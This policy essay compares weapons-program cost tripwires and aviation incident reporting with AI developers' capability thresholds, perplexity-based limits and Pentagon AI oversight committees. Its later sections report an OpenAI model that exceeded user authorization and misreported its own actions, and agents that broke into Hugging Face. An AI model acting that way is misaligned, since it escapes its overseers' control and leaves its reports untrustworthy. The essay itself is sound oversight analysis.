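Aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. Airlines and other operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the NTSB. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report lesser problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

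This anonymity would be harder to copy for AI companies than for their employees. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed report would often identify the company even with its name removed. An individual researcher is much harder to identify, particularly if the body receiving the report waits for several similar reports before raising the problem with the company.

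## Tripwires in defense programs and AI safety frameworks

Incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong. A tripwire can force action earlier, when a measurement passes a level that people agreed on in advance. The Pentagon's largest weapons programs have had a tripwire for rising costs since 1982, and AI developers have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities since 2023.

A working tripwire has five parts: a measure, a threshold, someone who takes the measurement, an action that must follow if the threshold is crossed, and someone who can waive that action. For a missile program, the measure could be the cost per missile and the threshold 25% above the plan. Someone needs the power to waive the action because a rule written years ahead will sometimes be wrong. But if the manager who wants the program to continue also takes the measurement and grants the waiver, the required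 action will probably rarely be taken.

### Rising costs and the Nunn-McCurdy Act

The Nunn-McCurdy Act covers weapons programs that the Pentagon expects to cost more than about $3.1 billion to buy or $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars. The measure is the cost per unit, such as a single aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) sets out two levels of breach:

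| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% | Notice to Congress |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% | Notice to Congress, then termination unless the defense secretary certifies the program |

The original baseline matters because the Pentagon can revise the current one. Suppose a program's unit cost rose by 14% three times and managers reset the baseline after each increase. The cost would never reach 15% above the current baseline, but it would end up 48% above the original one, which is a significant breach.

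Each military branch checks the unit costs of its large programs every quarter. If the branch's senior acquisition official finds a breach, the Pentagon has 45 days from the end of the quarter to notify Congress. A program office that expects a breach between quarterly reports must tell the official immediately, and the 45 days then run from that warning. Weapons costs rise slowly enough for a 45-day deadline to be reasonable, but AI models' time horizons grow by about a third in that time at the current doubling time.

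After a critical breach, the law presumes that the program will end. The text published by GovInfo, the government's online publisher, requires the secretary to reassess the program first. The reassessment covers the cost of finishing it as planned or with reduced requirements, the rough cost of alternatives, and how much money other programs would lose. The secretary must then terminate the program or certify that:

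- it is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would do the job
- the new cost estimates are reasonable
- it matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control further costs

Without the certification, the Pentagon can't commit money to major contracts for the program. At OpenAI, by contrast, a release goes ahead if the safety committee does nothing.

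### Which programs survive

The Pentagon counted 12 significant and 12 critical cost breaches in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. Managers may have become better at controlling costs, or they may have started with higher estimates that were harder to exceed.

Most programs with a critical breach have continued. But the Pentagon canceled a Navy missile defense program after a breach in 2001, and it declined to certify an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008.

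Some of the surviving programs had little wrong with them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that one of the law's measures divides a program's total cost, including development, by the number of units. If an aircraft costs $2 billion to develop and $10 million each to build, and the Pentagon plans to buy 100, the unit cost is $30 million. Cutting the order to 60 raises the unit cost by 44%, to about $43 million. That is a critical breach, even though total spending falls from $3 billion to $2.6 billion. Cuts like this directly caused some of the actual breaches. A waiver is the right response to a false alarm, so a high survival rate doesn't prove that the law is weak.

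The Air Force is developing the Sentinel missile to replace the Minuteman III, the country's land-based nuclear missile. It notified Congress of a critical cost breach in January 2024, and a Pentagon review completed that July confirmed that the problem was real. The Pentagon's cost office, which is independent of the Air Force, estimated that even a modified program would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*.

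A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had delegated the decision to William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief. LaPlante certified Sentinel, but he also withdrew its approval to enter engineering and manufacturing development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The Air Force had planned to have the first missiles ready in 2029. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* said the service aimed to regain the approval by the end of 2026 and have an initial capability in the early 2030s.

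The tripwire therefore set Sentinel back a stage but did not end it. As a result, people who were not running the program produced a new cost estimate, and a named official had to defend the decision to continue. The review did not reconsider whether the country needed the missile. John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, regretted that it had not considered whether to keep land-based missiles at their current level. People who write a tripwire should specify the questions the review must answer, or the reviewers may take the program's purpose for granted.

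GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) notes that withdrawing the approval also removed the related program baselines. Until the Pentagon approves new ones, Congress has no current official figure against which to judge further growth.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that notice comes too late, that the secretary has too much freedom to recertify programs, and that the law misses important costs. Operating and supporting a weapon generally accounts for two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost, but those costs don't count toward a breach. POGO wants to require congressional approval to continue a program after a critical breach, either the first time or after several breaches. The department that runs the program would then no longer control the waiver. Congress might not be much stricter,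 though, since many of its members represent districts where contractors build the weapons.

### Capability thresholds at three AI developers

AI developers' thresholds are harder to check than a limit on cost per missile. They mostly describe what a model could help someone do, so staff have to decide which test results would show that it can.

| Developer and policy | Example of a threshold | What crossing it requires |
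|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons | Stronger protection against theft of the model and against misuse |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | For High, adequate safeguards before release; for Critical, safeguards during development too |
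| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A review of the case that risks are acceptable before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

Some thresholds are easier to check than others. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A director could check this by asking for the dates. A threshold worded as "significantly help" is much harder to check, because it depends on who gets the help and what they could have found without it.

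Anthropic faced that uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and all its earlier models had needed only the second level. Opus 4 did better than those models on tests related to weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 but could no longer clearly rule this out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers that block dangerous conversations about weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model.

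Anthropic could do this because it had the safeguards ready. Treating "we can't rule it out" as crossing the threshold also removes a reason to leave the tests inconclusive. If a developer had to add safeguards only after proving that a model had crossed the threshold, a team under pressure to release the model could avoid them by running fewer tests. OpenAI did something similar two months later, treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

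Companies can also change the safeguards. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have been right that other thieves were a more pressing concern, but a change made so close to a deadline is hard to distinguish from weakening the standard to make it easier to meet.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two, one for AI that can do the work of a junior researcher and one for AI that can dramatically speed up progress. The policy that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also drops an earlier promise to hold back, whatever competitors did, if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

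Developers have good reasons to revise policies they wrote before they understood the technology. They could do so openly by adapting Nunn-McCurdy's two baselines and reporting each new model against both the current threshold and the original one. Directors could then see whether a model passed only because the threshold had moved.

### When the measure jumps

Anthropic tracks how fast its models improve on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It places models and tests on the same scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking every test. The shared scale also helps when a test becomes too easy. Understanding AI cites MMLU, a widely used test on which scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1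 in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93%, and a threshold on MMLU could no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made more than eight months of progress in two months in 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved told it in interviews that AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

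The explanation may well be correct, but the measurement had moved in the way that was supposed to cause concern, and the model's developer decided that the cause was harmless. In practice, that is close to a waiver. A board in this position could ask the outside reviewers whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the interviews.

### How far below the danger level to set a tripwire

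A developer that starts testing when a model is already dangerous has started too late. If testing and response take *m* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the tripwire has to sit at this fraction of the level of concern:

2^(−*m*/*d*)

Suppose a board decides that an AI agent needs much stronger controls once it has a time horizon of 40 hours. If those controls take three months to put in place and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, work on them should begin when the horizon reaches about 22 hours. That is 2^(−3/3.6), or about 56%, of the 40-hour threshold. The table gives the figure for other cases.

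| Time for testing and response | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% |
| 3 months | 56% | 74% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |

The time also has to include the wait for the next test. A developer that tests quarterly and needs three months to respond could take almost six months in total, so it would need a tripwire at about 31%. If it tested monthly, it could set the tripwire at about 46%.

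Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a buffer of this kind, measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the level of concern, and Anthropic planned to run them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model just below the trigger at one test could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the level of concern by the next. Effective compute could then grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching that level, while staff finished the tests and prepared safeguards.

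The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but it rises in steps as new models arrive. If a new model is twice as capable as the last, capability could go from 50% of the level of concern to 100%, passing a 56% tripwire without leaving anyone time to respond. A jump like Mythos Preview's would also use up a buffer designed for three months of ordinary progress. Testing partway through training would help with both problems.

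A low tripwire also has drawbacks. Staff will sometimes spend months preparing for a danger that never comes, and a developer that stopped all work at 31% would give up a lot for safety it might not need. Using two thresholds can reduce these problems, with the lower one requiring preparation and the higher one requiring a stop. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for this purpose. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the one for cyberattacks in 2025, so a later version might have reached the critical level within months.

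### Perplexity as a shared limit

Each developer sets its own thresholds, so a careful one can fall behind a rival with looser rules. To account for this, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a system with High capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It makes all these judgments itself. If every developer had a similar clause, one release without adequate safeguards could lead them all to relax their requirements.

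In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all developers would share. On November 22, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them on perplexity and other measurements. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these advances might outpace improvements in monitoring.

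Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

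OpenAI measures loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, puts the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in ability, which makes it hard to know where to set a limit. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

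On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal has a measure and a required action but lacks most of the other parts of a tripwire. According to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki had gone further in September and called for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

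Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

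OpenAI's own models illustrate the first objection. GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit on loss would have detected very little of the progress between those two models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised a similar problem with AI laws that assume capability comes from larger pretraining runs.

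A limit on perplexity could still allow more time to respond. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore, at most, roughly halve the speed of progress. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every seven months, and a tripwire with a three-month response could be set at 74% of the level of concern instead of 56%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, particularly if a limit led them to put all their effort into other methods. Kaplan thinks that heavier reliance on reinforcement learning may be more dangerous, in which case the slower progress could come with greater risk.

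OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) opens with the economists' saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Here a company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could game the score by choosing test code that is unusually hard to predict, or by moving some training material from pretraining to a later stage. Companies' scores also aren't comparable at present, because each company tests on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Mowshowitz considers this acceptable at first, since the change from one model to the next within a company is informative.

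An outside body could address part of this by testing every company's models on a secret set of text. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove one source of difference. Kaplan's post mentions evaluators working inside companies, independent testers, and regulatory scrutiny to discourage gaming. None of these would capture what perplexity leaves out, so a limit would also need tests of finished models.

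### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had already stopped one model because of tests on the finished product. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to add to ChatGPT and Codex that October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorized, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. An agent that does badly on both is harder to supervise because it is more likely to exceed its instructions and less likely to report having done so.

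A developer that compares each model with its predecessor doesn't have to decide how much deception is dangerous. But if the developer accepts slightly worse results each time, the declines can add up, as cost increases do when a weapons program keeps resetting its baseline. Comparing each model with a fixed earlier one as well would reveal the total decline.

The decision is good evidence that a company can keep to a safety standard when doing so costs money. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a harder case, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have waived the result. The standard also applied to a release, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal tests. To cover such tests, OpenAI would need a threshold that applies before a model gets access to tools. An outside evaluator who sees the results could tell the safety committee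 if managers let a failing model continue.

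## Senior AI committees in the US government

The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a weapons program's costs grow past set limits. For advanced AI, Congress instead ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials that meets every three months and a technical team that assesses AI models. Congress did not require the team to report to the committee, and the assessments are not due until the day after the committee closes.

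### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The committee began as *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July. It would have created a committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Congress renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and put it in the annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The act kept the bill's April 1, 2026 deadline for setting up the committee, which left the Pentagon 15 weeks.

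In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the U.S. Congress named 13 officials to the committee. The deputy defense secretary leads it jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The defense secretary can add more members.

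The committee's main duties are to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and managing the risks of AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI
- analyze where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading
- assess how US adversaries might use advanced AI, and develop defenses
- work out how advanced AI would affect military commanders
- develop a strategy that keeps people appropriately involved in decisions and able to override AI, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure it needs

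The deputy secretary must send Congress a report on the findings by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee closes on December 31, 2027. Section 1535 gives it no power to stop a program, although some of its members could probably do so in their regular jobs.

### Whether it has met, and who does its work

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the committee may have met privately.

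Senator Jim Banks requested a staff-level briefing on the committee within 60 days, in a letter his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He suggested questions for it, such as how well the Pentagon can predict, before their release, what Chinese models will be able to do. On May 14, six weeks after the deadline, the chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a House subcommittee a seven-page account of the Pentagon's AI work, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which did not mention the committee.

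The start date matters because the committee has little time before its report is due. If it met every three months, it could hold four meetings by the end of January if the first was in April 2026, but only two if the first was in October.

The law also gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, unlike the congressional intelligence committees, which have permanent staffs. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements.

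The Responsible AI Working Council, another Pentagon body, has coordinated the department's work on safe and trustworthy AI since 2021. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division that arranges its meetings had other priorities. In February 2026, only three of the 10 posts authorized for this work were filled.

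Officials from four parts of the department told Congress's auditor, GAO, that during the lapse they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommends that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and define how often the council meets. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

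The law already sets the steering committee's meeting schedule, so the committee is less likely to lapse completely. But somebody still has to choose its topics, gather evidence and write its papers. If nobody has that job, the members could meet every quarter and learn very little.

### The model assessment team

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to create a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to assess AI models. Its members represent the military branches, the commands, and the offices that manage technology and purchasing. The team must write a standard framework for assessing models' performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. The defense secretary must then use the framework to assess every major AI system.

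The next table compares the deadlines in both sections with the growth in AI time horizons since the act became law. It uses METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months and the slower one of seven months.

| Deadline | What the law requires | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the steering committee | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
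| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on particular AI applications | 11 times | 3.4 times |
| January 31, 2027 | Send Congress the committee's report | 13 times | 3.8 times |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 29 times | 5.6 times |
| December 31, 2027 | Close the committee | 110 times | 11 times |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 110 times | 11 times |

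The later figures assume that a trend measured mostly on software tasks will continue for two years, which it may not. But even at the slower rate, models' time horizons would be more than five times as long when the framework is due as when Congress asked for it. The team continues until the end of 2030, and the secretary must choose a successor by June of that year.

Basumallik and colleagues accept that the work is difficult and that Congress sometimes sets unrealistically short deadlines. They also think it was reasonable for Congress not to write performance standards into law, because the standards could quickly go out of date. But the Pentagon is buying models before the framework is finished. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered defense and intelligence officials to update their purchasing processes within 120 days so they could start using the most advanced models quickly. That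 deadline fell in early October, eight months before the framework is due.

The definition of a major system also leaves gaps, because it excludes systems that fewer than 500 people in the department use each year and systems still in research or testing. A powerful model that 50 intelligence analysts use would therefore fall outside the required assessments. AI agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face would also fall outside them, because OpenAI was still testing those agents.

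The secretary has to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. If the Pentagon finishes the framework six months late, the briefing can be six months late too. Congress would learn about delays sooner if the law required a briefing on a fixed date, whether or not the work was finished.

### Connecting the team to the committee

Neither section mentions the other, so the main connection between the two bodies is the chief digital and AI officer, who leads the team and sits on the committee. The under secretary for research and engineering also sits on the committee and has a representative on the team.

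These two officials are not independent sources. Until August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary, who now co-chairs the committee. Since then the officer has worked for the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, called the move a demotion. If the team found a serious problem, the news would probably have to pass through both officials to reach the deputy secretary.

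The chief digital and AI officer is also responsible for getting the department to use more AI. Stanley told Congress in May that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had gained more than 1.2 million users and deployed over 60,000 AI agents since its launch the previous December. He gave no figures for errors or incidents. A committee that got its information mainly from his office would depend on it the way a board depends on a chief executive who is its only source.

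The deputy secretary could address much of this without a new law. For example, the team could send every committee member a short paper a week before each meeting, with the same measurements every time:

- how many AI agents are in use, and how many can act without a person's approval
- which new models the department has adopted, and who tested them
- what share of important systems someone monitors continuously
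- what incidents and near misses have occurred since the last meeting

The committee should also hear when the answer is "we don't know". GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The sample is too small to represent the whole department.

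An office outside the chief digital and AI officer's control should check some of the figures, as the Pentagon's independent cost office did for the Sentinel missile. The team's technical members also need a way to contact the co-chairs between meetings.

The timing is harder to fix. The committee has to report four months before the framework is due, and it closes the day before the assessments are due. The team can finish early, and it could give the committee draft results on a few of the most important systems. Congress could also extend the committee by a year.

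The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) might change these arrangements, but it was still a bill on December 8. Basumallik and colleagues found that earlier versions included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Such reports could keep the committee informed between meetings if the final act sent them to its members. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have put the chief digital and AI officer in charge of preparing the department for AGI. That officer could continue the work after the committee closes, but the same office also promotes the use of AI.

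### AI governance boards in civilian agencies

Under the White House budget office's 2024 instructions, the deputy heads of large civilian departments were to do a similar job as chairs of AI governance boards. A deputy head can settle disputes between a technology office that wants to use a new tool and a legal office that objects. But deputy heads also help run the whole department, so they have little time to follow individual AI systems.

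GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, increased ninefold at 11 agencies from 2023 to 2024. If that growth was steady, the number of uses would have tripled between half-yearly meetings and grown by about 70% between quarterly ones. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and a count of uses doesn't show how risky they are. But a board that approved each use individually would still have had far more work by the end of the year.

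Agencies told GAO that they had trouble complying with federal policies while keeping up with the technology. The Department of Veterans Affairs also reported difficulty hiring and developing staff who understand AI.

A governance board could help offices learn from each other's mistakes. In a separate review, officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because agency policies did not require it. If one office signs a contract that gives it no right to test a model, the next office may well do the same. A board could fix that in one meeting by requiring every office to record what went wrong.

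These findings concern how agencies use and buy AI, so they don't establish how well the boards work. To judge that, an auditor would need the boards' minutes and a list of the problems staff knew about at the time of each meeting.

### Setting direction with old information

Senior officials could reasonably leave monitoring to others. The deputy secretary of defense can't read agents' logs, and quarterly meetings are too infrequent to catch most incidents. But few people below that level can decide which uses of AI to forbid, how much to spend on testing, or whether speed matters more than caution. Those decisions can outlast any one model. Section 1535 mostly follows this division of labor, since it calls for the committee to produce policies, forecasts and a strategy.

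The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy clearly favors speed. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board to target anything that slows AI down. The committee is senior enough to decide whether a safety test is a necessary check or a barrier, but the assessment team probably isn't.

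The objection is that officials who don't follow a program may set a direction that no longer fits it. Stanley told Congress that AI had shortened the time needed for targeting in the war with Iran "from days into seconds". Suppose the committee had earlier required an officer to approve every target. An officer with days to decide could compare several sources and ask for more images, but one with only seconds could do little more than approve the target. The department would still be following the rule, so a quarterly compliance report would show no problem.

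Revising policies frequently only partly solves the problem. In 2024 the Pentagon adopted a process for checking once a year whether its AI strategy needed updating, which satisfied an earlier GAO recommendation. But at the current doubling time, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Even a committee that met quarterly would need someone to tell it which policies to reconsider.

The committee could make this easier by listing the facts that each policy relies on. The rule on targets, for example, might rely on officers having at least ten minutes to examine the evidence. Ten minutes would then be a tripwire. The assessment team would measure the actual time and tell the co-chairs as soon as it fell below that. The senior officials would still set the direction, because the committee would have to change the rule, slow the system down or explain why less time was enough.
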